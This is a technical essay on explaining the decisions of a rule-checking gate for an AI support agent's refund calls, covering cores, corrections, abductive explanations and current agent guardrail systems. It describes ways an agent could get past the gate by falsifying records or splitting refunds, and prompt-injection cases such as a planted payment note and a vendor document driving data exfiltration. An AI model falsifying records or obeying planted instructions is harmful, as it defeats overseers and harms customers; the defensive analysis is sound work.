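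The list of MUSes can be far shorter than the list of MCSes, or far longer. Ten unrelated conflicts with three members each give only ten MUSes but 3¹⁰, or 59,049, MCSes. The policy with ten duplicated steps in the previous section has 1,024 MUSes but only 11 MCSes. One of the 11 changes the one fact, and each of the others removes both copies of one step. An overseer would learn more from those 11 than from any selection of the MUSes.

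An MCS is only a candidate for what is wrong. Reiter's example is a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits and gets both digits of the result wrong. It has three diagnoses, because one gate may be faulty by itself, or a second gate may be faulty together with either of two others. Reiter calls a diagnosis a conjecture and discusses how further measurements can decide between competing ones. At the shop, the solver can show that the refund would go through if F3 were different, but someone has to contact the customer or the bank to find out whether the record is wrong.

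### Growing a satisfiable set

A program can find one MCS in a single pass, as with the deletion algorithm. It starts with a satisfiable set and adds each remaining constraint that keeps the set satisfiable. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* calls this step "grow", the counterpart of shrinking a conflicting set to an MUS. In the refund case, the program starts with *refund* alone and goes through the list from F1 to R3. It adds all four facts, leaves out R1, which conflicts with F1 and F2, leaves out R2, which conflicts with F3, and adds R3. The constraints left out, R1 and R2, are an MCS.

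"Waive both rules" is about the worst advice that a gate could give, and it comes purely from the order of the list. If the program starts with the rules, all three fit. So does F1, since a manager might have approved. F2 and F3 no longer fit, and the result is {F2, F3}. Constraints near the top have the best chance of staying, so a shop can protect its rules to some extent by listing them first. (The left-out groups in Gamba and colleagues' search for the cheapest core were also MCSes.)

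Growing produces a minimal set, which may not be the smallest or have the lowest total weight. Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) is the problem of satisfying as many soft constraints as possible or, if they have weights, the greatest total weight. The constraints that the best solution leaves unsatisfied form an MCS with the lowest total weight. *Relaxation search* (2014) distinguishes MaxSAT, which requires a lowest-weight set to remove, from the search for an MCS, which requires only a minimal one. *On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets*, by Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues, describes a MaxSAT solver and repeated calls to an ordinary SAT solver as established ways to compute MCSes. If all weights are equal in the refund case, the best solution satisfies five of the seven soft constraints, and all six MCSes tie.

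### Protecting rules, and objecting to a correction

Weights can break the tie. Suppose the shop assigns a weight of 1 to getting an approval (F2), 3 to changing the account record (F3), 5 to lowering the amount (F1) and 20 to waiving any rule. Then {F2, F3} has a total weight of 4 and {F1, F3} a total of 8, while every correction that waives a rule totals at least 21.

A high weight does not protect a rule completely. In a larger case, the solver would waive the rule if the alternative were to change seven facts with a weight of 3 each. Marques-Silva and Janota therefore treat a hard constraint as one whose weight exceeds the sum of all the soft weights. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), which looks for faults in C programs and circuits, likewise takes its corrections only from the soft constraints.

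If the hard constraints conflict with each other, there is no correction. For example, if R2 and F3 are both hard, changing other constraints will not allow the refund. This would be useful for a manager to know before looking for a way to approve it.

The manager may still ask why a correction includes a particular item. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) proves that for each member of an MCS, some MUS contains that member and no other member of the MCS, so there is always an answer. If the correction is {F2, F3} and the manager asks why an approval isn't enough, the answer is the conflict {F3, R2}, which an approval would not resolve.

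Russo and colleagues infer diagrams of cause and effect from data. Their program starts with a list of statistical test results, each classifying two variables as dependent or independent. With limited data the results often contradict each other. The program gives less reliable results less weight, then drops the set with the lowest total weight whose removal makes the rest compatible. In one example with 14 results, it drops three of the five wrong results and keeps all nine correct ones.

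A user who disagrees with a correction can raise the cost of an item or make it hard, and then run the solver again. At the shop, a manager who refuses to approve the refund makes F2 hard, and the lowest-cost correction becomes {F1, F3}. Raising the cost of F2 from 1 to anything above 5 has the same effect. Russo and colleagues tried 742 such requests to reinstate a dropped result on their smaller datasets, and every one led to a consistent correction of minimum cost.

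The correction then meets the user's demand, even if the user is wrong. In another of their examples, the user insists on a test result that is false. The program keeps that result and drops two others, one of which is true.

The costs also mean different things in these two cases. Russo and colleagues' costs measure how reliable a result is, so the lowest-cost correction is a guess about what is wrong. The shop's costs measure effort, so its lowest-cost correction is advice about what to do, and it may involve changing an accurate account record because that record is easy to change.

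### Rules that conflict with each other

Now add a fact and a rule to the refund case:

- F5: The complaint is urgent (*urgent*).
- R4: Urgent complaints must be refunded the same day (*urgent* → *refund*).

This time *refund* is not a hard constraint, and the solver may make it true or false. As with the earlier obligation to refund every verified customer, the facts and rules conflict either way. There are two MUSes:

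- {F1, F2, F5, R1, R4}
- {F3, F5, R2, R4}

Both conflicts contain F5 and R4, so removing either one ends both. The eight MCSes are {F5}, {R4} and the six pairs from before. After removing F5 or R4, the only consistent outcome is to refuse the refund, while after removing any of the pairs, it is to pay it.

If all constraints have equal weight, a MaxSAT solver returns {F5} or {R4}, because the others have two members. Choosing {F5} means deciding that the complaint isn't urgent. That is right if someone misclassified the complaint, but the solver has no evidence of this and would return the same result if the customer really did need the money that day.

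The person who maintains the rules can make all the facts hard, so that only rules can be removed. This leaves two MCSes, {R4} and {R1, R2}. Removing either R4, the rule about urgent complaints, or both of the other rules would then resolve the conflict.

### Priorities and exceptions

The shop can settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the rules. If R1 and R2 rank above R4, the correction is {R4}, and the gate refuses the refund. A program can express the ranking with weights, as long as each rule outweighs all the lower-ranked rules together. Suppose the shop ranks R4 highest but gives it a weight of 3, with 2 each for R1 and R2. The solver then drops R4, the most important rule, because its weight is less than the combined weight of 4 for the other two. To prevent this, R4 needs a weight above 4.

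Another way is to write the exceptions into the rule. R4 could become

(*urgent* ∧ *on_file* ∧ (*approved* ∨ amount ≤ 200)) → *refund*

This version requires a refund only when R1 and R2 would permit it, so the conflict disappears. But R4 now repeats the conditions of two other rules. Someone who later raises the limit in R1 to $300 must also change R4.

Policy languages have general settings for this purpose. XACML, a standard for access rules, has "deny-overrides", under which a prohibition prevails over a permission, and "permit-overrides", which does the reverse. With deny-overrides, the gate would refuse the urgent refund. But R4 is an obligation, so the shop would still be failing a customer who was promised a same-day refund by its policy. A refusal that leaves an obligation unmet should go to a person, with that obligation (here R4) in the explanation.

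### When a new fact can withdraw a conclusion

Exceptions often depend on missing information. For example, a rule R1′ might require the gate to refuse refunds over $200 unless an approval is on record. If there is no approval, it follows that the gate must refuse, but this no longer follows once someone adds an approval to the record. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic. It undermines the methods described so far, because adding constraints to a conflicting set can now remove the conflict.

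Suppose a manager has approved the $450 refund and the approval is recorded as fact A. The refund is blocked only because the account is still not on file. The deletion algorithm might start by leaving out A. The remaining facts and rules still conflict because of the account, so it drops A permanently. Next it leaves out F3. The rest still conflict, but only because there is no longer an approval to satisfy R1′. The algorithm therefore drops F3 too and ends with {F1, R1′}. This explanation wrongly attributes the block to a refund over $200 with no approval, and the manager who approved it would have good reason to distrust the gate.

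*Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) solves this with a stricter definition. A subset is strongly inconsistent only if it conflicts and still conflicts no matter what else from the full set is added. {F3, R2} meets this definition, but {F1, R1′} does not, because adding A ends the conflict. With this definition, the hitting-set duality holds again in any logic. However, a program must also consider the larger sets, which can make the problem harder to compute.

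Corrections have the same difficulty, since removing more constraints can bring a conflict back. *On Minimal Corrections in ASP* (Janota and Marques-Silva, 2014) studies how to find minimal corrections in answer set programming, which reasons from missing information in this way. Russo and colleagues also use answer set programming, but their program leaves a dropped fact open instead of treating it as absent. If A is open, the solver can assume an approval exists, so {F1, R1′} no longer looks like a conflict. Leaving dropped facts open may be the simpler solution for a gate.

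### Advice for people whose requests a system refuses

People who ask for access to a file or a database also want to know what would have to change. *EXTree* (Chowdary and Sural, 2026) computes this for attribute-based access control, in which rules allow a request based on attributes of the user, the resource and the circumstances.

The program arranges the rules in a tree. Each level tests one attribute, such as the user's role, and each leaf allows the request. The system refuses any request that doesn't reach a leaf. The program then starts from the point where the request failed, looks for leaves the request could have reached, and adds up the weights of the attributes that would have to change. By default, circumstances have weights of 0 to 40, attributes of the user 50 to 90, and attributes of the resource 80 to 100.

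The search is fast. On an artificial policy with 2,000 rules, it took 2.4 milliseconds per refusal when the tree tested hard-to-change attributes first and the search tried easy changes first. It proposed four changes on average, which is a lot for someone who wants to open a file. On a small hospital policy with six rules, the average was 1.4.

These are not always the smallest changes. On the hospital policy, even the most exhaustive search of that tree found corrections with an average cost of 88.6. A different arrangement of the same rules gave an average of 75.5 for the same refusals, with a single change each time. Limits on how far the search can go may also make it miss the lowest-cost change. A MaxSAT solver that runs to completion finds the lowest cost regardless of how the rules are arranged.

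One of Chowdary and Sural's examples seems to contain a mistake. The system refuses an HR manager who has medium clearance, because the rule for HR managers requires low clearance. Two of the four search strategies advise changing the department to Finance, at a cost of 50, but none of the example's three rules would allow that request either. Changing the clearance to low would work, at a cost of 70. A system can catch such errors by running the corrected request through the gate before showing the advice. This check would also be worthwhile when a language model writes the advice.

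Chowdary and Sural measured speed, cost and how often the program found a correction, but they didn't test the advice on people.

### Changing the record instead of the situation

A list of corrections also shows an employee how to get past the gate without serving the purpose of the rules. R2 is meant to ensure that the money reaches the customer, and an account on file is only a sign that it will. An employee who reads {F2, F3} could ask the customer to confirm the account, or could simply add account 7731 to the record. The gate will accept either. Similarly, an employee who reads F1 could split the $450 refund into three refunds of $150, none of which needs approval. Once R4 is in force, an employee who would rather not pay can mark the complaint as not urgent.

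The risk is greater if the agent itself receives the list. An agent trying to complete a refund may treat the list as instructions, and if it can edit customer records, it can put the account on file with one more tool call. Ranking corrections by effort increases the risk, since the facts that are easiest to change are often the easiest to falsify.

One reply is to hide part of the policy. Chowdary and Sural's program can exclude corrections that would reveal confidential attributes, but the number of corrections it finds falls quickly as more is hidden. On an artificial policy with 1,000 rules, it found a correction for every refusal when 80% of the attribute values were visible, for 53% of refusals when half were visible, and for none at 30% or below. Hiding a simple limit may not work either, because someone who can submit refunds could find the $200 threshold in about nine attempts by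 halving the range each time.

It seems better to show people only the corrections they have the authority to make. The solver can do this if every constraint they cannot change is hard. For a manager who can grant approvals but cannot change account records, only F2 is soft, and the solver reports that no correction exists. The case then goes to whoever is responsible for accounts, who should have evidence before changing a record. The agent needs to be told only that it must hand the case to a person.

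The organisation can also improve the rules. If a correction on the list would be unacceptable in practice, the rule probably leaves out part of its purpose. R1 could apply to the total refunded to a customer within a week, which would stop people from splitting a refund. R2 could require that the customer has confirmed the account, or that it has been on file for 30 days. Before the gate goes into use, the people who maintain the rules could look for such shortcuts in the corrections for a few typical refusals. They won't find all of them, because a recorded fact is always a stand-in for something the gate cannot observe. The list shows ways around the rules, which makes it useful to the people who maintain them but risky in the hands of an agent or anyone who gains from the refund.

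## Which facts are enough to settle the decision, and why is "allowed" harder to explain?

A manager handling one refund usually takes the rules as given and wants to know which facts of the case settled the decision, whether the refund was blocked or allowed. Cores and corrections don't answer this for an allowed refund, because a solver finds them only where there is a conflict. An abductive explanation (AXp) covers both decisions. It is a minimal set of the facts of a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are.

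### Two meanings of abduction

In its older, classical sense, abduction starts from background knowledge and an observation, and looks for a hypothesis that is consistent with the knowledge and, together with it, entails the observation. Suppose an auditor sees that the gate blocked a $450 refund last month, but the log recorded only the amount. Given R1, a missing approval would explain the block. So would an account that was not on file, given R2, or an unverified customer, given R3. The auditor has to choose among these hypotheses, and much of the research is about how to do so. *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026), for example, ranks competing hypotheses to select a minimal one.

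The gate had all four facts, and the AXp picks out just enough of them to settle the decision, so it involves no guessing. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, treats this as a special case of abduction, in which the observation is the decision and the only hypotheses are the true facts of the case.

*Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports a result by Eiter and Gottlob that deciding whether a classical problem has any explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as finding the smallest core. Finding an AXp is a special case and is much easier. All the facts together settle the decision, so an AXp always exists, and a program can find one by starting from the full list and shrinking it.

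### The facts behind a block

Let *v* be the actual facts of a case, *x* any combination of values that the facts could have had, and κ(*x*) the gate's decision on *x*. The actual decision is κ(*v*) = *c*. A set *X* of facts is sufficient for the decision if

∀*x*: (*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in *X*) → κ(*x*) = *c*

An AXp is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any member. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set *Y* for which

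∃*x*: (*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* not in *Y*) ∧ κ(*x*) ≠ *c*

In other words, some change to the facts in *Y*, with all the others left alone, reverses the decision. Both definitions work for any function κ, including a neural network, though a refund policy is far easier to reason about. The shop's gate allows a refund exactly when

(amount ≤ 200 ∨ *approved*) ∧ *on_file* ∧ *verified*

The blocked refund has two AXps, {F1, F2} and {F3}, which are the minimal cores with their rules removed. It also has two CXps, {F1, F3} and {F2, F3}, which are the corrections that remained when only facts could change.

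Marques-Silva shows that this holds in general. The solver receives κ(*x*) ≠ *c* as a hard constraint and the facts as soft constraints. These constraints conflict because the facts force the decision to be *c*. Each MUS of this problem is an AXp and each MCS is a CXp. The AXps are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the CXps and vice versa, and the deletion algorithm finds an AXp with one solver call per fact. For a blocked refund, κ(*x*) ≠ *c* means the refund goes through and breaks no rule, so the hard constraints are *refund* and R1 to R3.

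An AXp can be much shorter than a record of the checks the program ran. One of Marques-Silva's examples classifies tic-tac-toe positions with a decision tree, a chart of successive tests that ends in a decision. For one position, the tree tests five squares, but two of them, the top right and bottom right, are enough to guarantee the result. Lists of rules have similar problems. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found contradictory overlaps and redundant conditions so often in rule sets that existing tools had learned from data that it calls working out explanations by hand unrealistic. A refund policy written by people may be cleaner, but it may not stay that way after a few years of amendments.

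### The facts behind a permission

Now the agent proposes a refund of $150. The account is on file, the customer's identity is verified, and a manager has approved the refund, although the amount didn't require approval. The solver finds no conflict between the refund, the facts and the rules, so there is no core to report.

The reduction supplies the missing conflict. Since the decision was to allow, the hard constraint is now that the gate blocks the refund:

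(amount > 200 ∧ ¬*approved*) ∨ ¬*on_file* ∨ ¬*verified*

The facts contradict each of the three alternatives. For the facts in an explanation to still contradict each one, they have to include the account, the identity, and either the amount or the approval.

| | $450 refund, blocked | $150 refund, allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AXps | {amount, approval}, {account} | {amount, account, identity}, {approval, account, identity} |
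| CXps | {amount, account}, {approval, account} | {account}, {identity}, {amount, approval} |

As with cores, the deletion algorithm's result depends on the order of the list. It drops either the amount or the approval, whichever it tests first, and keeps the other.

### Why a permission takes more explaining

Suppose a policy has *m* prohibitions, each a list of conditions, and a gate blocks any action that meets all the conditions of at least one prohibition. The facts that one matching prohibition tests are sufficient to explain a block, however many other rules there are.

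An explanation of a permission must include, for each of the *m* prohibitions, at least one fact that keeps it from applying. If the facts can vary independently, the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of *m* groups of facts, one group for each prohibition. An AXp never needs more than *m* facts, and it needs fewer when one fact keeps several prohibitions from applying. For example, a customer's verified identity might keep a dozen prohibitions from applying.

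There can also be too many AXps to list. Suppose there are 30 prohibitions, and each fails on two facts that no other rule tests. Every AXp then has 30 facts, and there are 2³⁰ of them, more than a billion. But there are only 30 CXps, each with two facts. In general, a permission under such a policy has at most *m* CXps, because each one contains exactly the facts that would have to change for some prohibition to apply. A list of the changes that would have blocked the action is often the better explanation for an overseer.

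Researchers who learn rules from data have found the same asymmetry. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) criticises earlier methods whose rules predict only one of two classes and leave the other as the default. Explaining why a case falls into the default class requires showing that none of the rules apply to it, so the explanation can't be succinct.

### Checking an explanation

Checking whether a given set of facts is sufficient can be easy for a permission and hard for a block. For a permission, a program goes through the prohibitions once and looks in each for a condition that those facts contradict. The set is sufficient if every prohibition has such a condition.

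To explain a block, the program must show that at least one prohibition applies whatever the remaining facts are, though which one applies may depend on those facts. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on sale items bought with a gift card, and another rule forbids refunds on sale items bought in any other way. "It was a sale item" then guarantees a block, although neither rule applies on that fact alone. With many rules, the program must check whether a list of alternatives, each a combination of conditions, covers every possible case. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) notes that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all inputs. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) compares kinds of classifier on nine explanation and verification tasks, and finds that all nine are tractable for decision trees but none is tractable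 for lists of alternatives of this kind.

This matters less for a gate, because the conditions of any matching prohibition already form a sufficient set. The gate can therefore explain a block without a solver, and needs one only to find out whether a shorter explanation exists, such as one that cites the sale item but not the gift card. The explanation for a permission is longer, but a very simple program can check it, so an auditor could verify it without relying on the gate's software.

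### When facts depend on each other

The definitions so far let every fact vary freely, but in practice facts are often linked. If only verified customers can put an account on file, then an account on file guarantees a verified identity, and the AXps of the $150 refund shrink to {amount, account} and {approval, account}.

These explanations are shorter, but they hold only as long as the account system enforces the link. The longer explanation is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the system enforces it, because it lists identity as a separate fact to check.

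*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that links between facts can also produce explanations that are formally correct but superfluous. Suppose the shop drops R3 and keeps the link. A refund to an unverified customer is still blocked, because such a customer cannot have an account on file. "The identity is not verified" is enough to guarantee the block, although no remaining rule mentions identity. An employee who read this explanation might look for a rule that doesn't exist. In one of the paper's examples, the number of superfluous explanations grows exponentially with the number of facts.

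They solve this by comparing how many possible cases each explanation covers. "The account is not on file" covers every case in which the customer is unverified, and others, so it replaces the explanation about identity. Finding such an explanation takes more computation than finding an ordinary AXp.

### Which facts to check when a wrong permission is the costly error

Since customers rarely complain about a refund they received, auditors have to look for wrong permissions themselves, usually in a sample of the log. They can't investigate every fact behind every action.

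An auditor can use the CXps to decide which records to check first. For the $150 refund, {account} and {identity} each contain a single fact, so if either record is wrong, the refund should not have gone through. The CXp {amount, approval} contains two facts, so an error in only one of them would not change the decision. Even if the approval were forged, this refund would still be within the rules, though an auditor would want to know about the forgery for other reasons.

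Now suppose the gate allows a $450 refund with approval, an account on file and a verified identity. The only AXp is {approval, account, identity}, and each of these three facts is also a CXp by itself. At this amount, the approval deserves as much attention as the other two facts.

An AXp takes the recorded facts as true, so it would not show that an employee had added the payee account just to get past the gate. But it leads the auditor to the right record, and it would be more useful if it included who entered each fact and when.

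### When no rule mentions the action

Suppose the agent uses a different tool to try to give the customer $450 in store credit. R1 to R3 apply only to refunds. If the policy consists of prohibitions and the gate allows everything else, the credit goes through, whoever the customer is.

The AXp contains one fact, that the tool is the one for store credit, and this is enough to defeat all three prohibitions. The explanation is very short, but this is the kind of permission that an auditor should worry about most. A gate should distinguish "three rules apply to this tool and the call complies with them" from "no rule applies to this tool", because both come out as "allowed".

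The AXp is also short because it treats the rules as given. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) instead measures an explanation by the number of conditions someone would have to show a customer who asked about a decision. If no rule applies, that number is the size of the rule set, because the customer needs to see that every rule fails. In an ordered list, where the first matching rule decides, the explanation must include that rule and all the rules before it.

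*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a rule set as a list of combinations of conditions, plus a default outcome for cases that match none of them. A gate that permits by default needs a rule for everything it should stop. One that denies by default needs a rule for everything it should let through. The shop's refund policy would then consist of two permissions:

- Allow a refund if the amount is at most $200, the account is on file and the identity is verified.
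- Allow a refund if a manager has approved it, the account is on file and the identity is verified.

These are the two AXps of the $150 refund, rewritten as rules. One matching permission now explains why a refund went through, while explaining a block requires showing that neither permission applies. The AXps and CXps of refunds stay the same, because they depend on what the gate decides and not on how the rules are written. But explanations that cite rules become short for allowed refunds and potentially long for blocked ones.

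The larger difference is in cases nobody thought of. The gate now blocks the store credit and can report that no rule permits it. An employee who needs to issue credit will ask for a new rule, which reveals the omission. With permission as the default, the omission may go unnoticed until someone examines a summary of everything the policy allows.

Listing every permission can be impractical. The policy with 30 prohibitions would need more than a billion. An organisation is more likely to write a few broad permissions, with prohibitions that override them. The explanation of an allowed action then includes the permission that matched and the prohibitions that did not, and the list of prohibitions is as long as before. Citing the permission is useful only if it is reasonably specific. If the rule is that the support agent may call any tool, the gate nominally denies by default but allows every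 call that no prohibition blocks.

### An early attempt with hospital records

Hospitals have long tended to let many employees open a patient's record and to look for misuse in the log afterwards. Detailed access rules are hard to maintain when medical students and residents may change departments every week, and a rule that keeps a doctor out of a record can harm a patient. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried to explain these permitted accesses automatically, so that patients could see why someone had opened their record and compliance staff could concentrate on the accesses left unexplained.

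They decided against citing the access rule that had applied, because far more people have permission to open a record than have a reason to. The rule "Clinical staff may open records" would also permit a nurse to look up a celebrity. Instead, they searched the rest of the hospital's database for a reason. In their system, an explanation is a chain of records that connects the patient to the employee who opened the file, such as an appointment between the two. An appointment with another doctor counts only if a further record connects that doctor to the employee.

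They tested the idea on a week-long log from the University of Michigan Health System, which held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple kinds of explanation covered 90% of the accesses: an appointment, a visit, a document the employee had produced, or an earlier access by the same employee to the same record.

The last kind, an earlier access by the same employee, accounted for most of the explained accesses. It is weak evidence, because the earlier access may itself have been improper. When an employee opened a record for the first time that week, the other three kinds explained only 11% of accesses. In 75% of these first accesses, the patient did have an appointment, visit or document in the database, but the entries typically named the doctor in charge and not the nurses.

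Fabbri and LeFevre filled this gap by grouping employees who had opened the same patients' records during the first six days. One group matched the cancer centre. The system could then explain a nurse's access if the patient had an appointment with a doctor in the nurse's group. On the seventh day, it explained over 94% of all accesses. At that rate, a full week would still leave up to 270,000 accesses unexplained.

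To see how often the system explained accesses that had no good reason, they added an equal number of fake ones, pairing employees with patients at random. With the broadest inferred groups, more than 90% of the first accesses it explained were real, but the figure for those groups fell to 66% when they added data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology. The test is also lenient, because a random employee rarely has any connection to a random patient. An employee who snoops on a neighbour being treated in their own ward does have one, so the system would explain that access.

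*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013) extended the approach by adding diagnoses as a source of reasons. The company Maize Analytics then built a product on it. On a slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the developers advertise that their tool filters out 95–99% of accesses. The security company Imprivata later took over the product, and alerts in its *Investigation Reviewer Guide* (2022) still carry the abbreviation EBAS, for "explanation-based auditing system".

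A shop could audit its agent's permitted refunds in a similar way. A refund would count as explained if the database linked it to a return or complaint from the same customer, and a reviewer would see any refunds without such a link. This would provide more information than an AXp, which shows only why the refund complied with the rules, but it still wouldn't show why the model proposed the refund. The shop should accept only records that the agent cannot create, because a misbehaving agent could otherwise create records to justify its own refunds.

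### Shorter explanations that are probably right

Even a minimal explanation may be too long to read. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites psychological studies in which people could hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory, and could usually work with only four or five when the pieces interact. An AXp for an action that passed 30 prohibitions could easily exceed both limits.

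One option is to look for the shortest AXp, which *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) calls a minimum-size AXp. As with cores, the shortest is generally harder to find than a merely minimal one, and finding it doesn't help if even the shortest has 30 facts.

A probabilistic AXp gives up some certainty instead. It is a small set of facts that makes the decision likely. Its error is the probability that another case with the same values for those facts would get a different decision:

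P(κ(*x*) ≠ *c* | *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in *X*)

Koriche and colleagues illustrate this with an invented loan application. A strict explanation of the approval needs six conditions, including income, debts, citizenship and time in employment. An explanation that uses only income and debts might have an error of 2%, meaning that one in 50 applicants who match on both would be refused.

Explanations of permissions are harder to shorten in this way too. Suppose each of the shop's four facts is equally likely to be true or false, so that half of all refunds are over $200. Then "the amount is $450" correctly predicts a block in 87.5% of cases, and "the account is not on file" does so every time. For the allowed $150 refund, the best pair of facts is the account and the identity, which is wrong 25% of the time. Every other pair is wrong at least half the time.

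These figures depend on the coin toss. If 98% of the shop's customers with an account on file are also verified, "the amount is $150 and the account is on file" has an error of only 2%. But that rate is for ordinary customers and doesn't apply to an attacker who has found a way to add an account without verification, which is the kind of case an auditor of permissions is looking for.

Probabilities also break the algorithms that rely on monotonicity. With the coin toss, a refund has an 81% chance of being blocked when nothing is known about it. Adding the true fact that the customer is verified lowers this to 62.5%. Because adding facts can make an explanation worse, removing them one at a time no longer guarantees a minimal set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that for decision trees and some other simple classifiers, the one-at-a-time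 method is fast and still usually gives a minimal set. For logical circuits in general, the problem is far harder than satisfiability.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) studied AXps that also guarantee a minimum level of confidence in a model's prediction, and found that they were often only slightly longer than ordinary AXps.

A customer whose refund the gate has blocked may be satisfied with a short explanation that is right 98% of the time. For an auditor of permissions, CXps are a safer way to keep explanations short. For example, "This refund would have been blocked if the account had not been on file" cites only one fact and is exactly true.

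## What do current agent systems report when they block an action?

When the main agent systems of 2025 and 2026 block a call, they mostly report a rule that it broke, sometimes with advice on what to do next. This report is simpler than the minimal cores and corrections that solvers can compute, and it usually goes to the agent rather than to a person. For the blocked $450 refund, the report might contain R1, both R1 and R2, or no rule, depending on the system.

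### One broken rule or all of them

Winston and colleagues' gate, which checks each call with Z3, is the closest to the methods described so far. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, it reduced violations and maintained overall task accuracy. The gate needs only the solver's verdict to block a call, but Z3 can also return a core if the constraints have labels, so a gate of this design could report {F3, R2} with little extra work.

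When Sankar and colleagues' gate refuses a call, it returns the identifiers of every failed rule, the evidence, and a hint in plain language such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". They write policies in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and its rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent read an order before changing it. The gate allows a call only if some permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check ends in an error. They proved that the gate's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy, but the proof does not cover the hints.

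For the refund, this gate would list R1 and R2, so a manager would see both problems at once. If the facts are treated as hard constraints, a solver could add nothing to this list.

Cedar, the policy language of AWS's gate for agents, also reports all the rules that determined a decision. R1 could look like this in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 200 && !context.approved };
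```

Cedar returns its decision with diagnostics: a list of rules and a list of errors. If any prohibitions match, Cedar denies the request and lists them all. If only permissions match, it allows the request and lists those. If nothing matches, it denies the request and returns an empty list of rules.

How much an overseer learns therefore depends on how the shop wrote its policy. If R1 and R2 are prohibitions, the diagnostics contain both. If the policy consists of the two permissions from the previous section, neither matches, so the diagnostics contain no rule. Someone then has to compare the facts with each permission to find out why the gate blocked the refund.

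The list of errors can matter more when Cedar allows a request than when it denies one. Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate, for instance because the request lacks a value the rule refers to. If the skipped rule is a prohibition, the action may go through. Checking the rules against a schema beforehand prevents most such errors, but anyone auditing permissions should still check the list. Sankar and colleagues' gate avoids the problem by refusing the call in such cases.

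### Facts that a language model infers

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordered list of nine rules, and the first matching rule determines the outcome. The rules refer to five properties that a language model infers for each call: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the request is clear, whether the request is risky, whether the tool serves the request, and whether the request justifies the arguments. The rules don't mention amounts or accounts.

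In the paper's example, Alice asks an agent to return $1,500 to Bob, but the list of transactions contains a note from an attacker, Eve, asking for the money. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the fourth rule denies the call because the tool fits Alice's request but the recipient does not. The agent receives a message that the user never specified this recipient, and can then pay Bob.

The gate stops at the first match, so the agent gets only one reason even when several apply. If the shop's gate worked this way, its report on the refund would include only R1 and leave out the account.

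The inferred properties also vary from run to run. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 requests 20 times with identical inputs. The decision was the same every time for 21 of the requests, but for 18 of those 21, at least one of the five properties changed between runs. An auditor who reads one log entry can't tell whether another run would have recorded different grounds for the same decision.

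### Messages that come with a rule

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose policies are written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones until nothing more follows. FORGE keeps a graph of the messages, tool calls and results that may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted input and sensitive data influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, opens a confidential file and tries to email the file's contents to an outsider. FORGE derives from the graph that the email depends on both the document and the file, and blocks it.

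That derivation would be a useful explanation for an overseer because it connects the email to the two documents. The agent receives only a warning that the action would leak sensitive data influenced by untrusted input, and advice against emailing external addresses. This message doesn't identify either document and seems to be standard text for the rule.

A standard message can still be enough for an agent to recover from a block. Another of Palumbo and colleagues' policies stops a coding agent from publishing code until security scanners have checked every recent edit. In their example, the agent had written a search function open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command. FORGE blocked the upload and returned a message that the edits needed a scan. The scanner found the flaw, the agent rewrote the function, and the upload went through after new scans.

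In another example, an agent answers a manager's question about an employee's availability and mentions the employee's medical appointments. The system blocks this answer, and the model then receives only the rejected answer and the reason for the rejection. It no longer has the private messages behind the answer, so it can remove details but has no source for new ones. Its second answer gives only the times.

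Some of the advice given to blocked agents would produce a stream of unwelcome requests if the approver were a human manager. In one drug-safety system, agents need approval before they look up drug labels. Blocked agents receive a message with instructions to request approval repeatedly and the line "Do not exit if denied on the first attempt". The researchers designed the message this way to test whether agents could follow a procedure with several steps, and all 15 runs reached the correct answer.

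### Does the explanation help the agent?

Two of the teams compared explanations with bare refusals. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen language models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-bench tasks. After a bare refusal, the agents often just repeated the call. Returning the failed rules and the hint instead reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and then carried out the action more often, in 48 of 526 cases compared with 34 of 620 after bare refusals. In many of the remaining cases, the agent probably should not have carried out the action at all.

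Task success was 68.9% without the explanations and 70.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). For the largest model, it fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations can't be the main cause of that drop, because this model solved 43 tasks only without them, and in 35 of those the gate refused nothing during the run with explanations.

Ma and colleagues chose 70 cases with attacker-planted instructions in which their gate had blocked at least one call. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on each case with three kinds of response to a block.

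| Response to a block | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Blocked cases with a further block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 2.9% | 76.7% |
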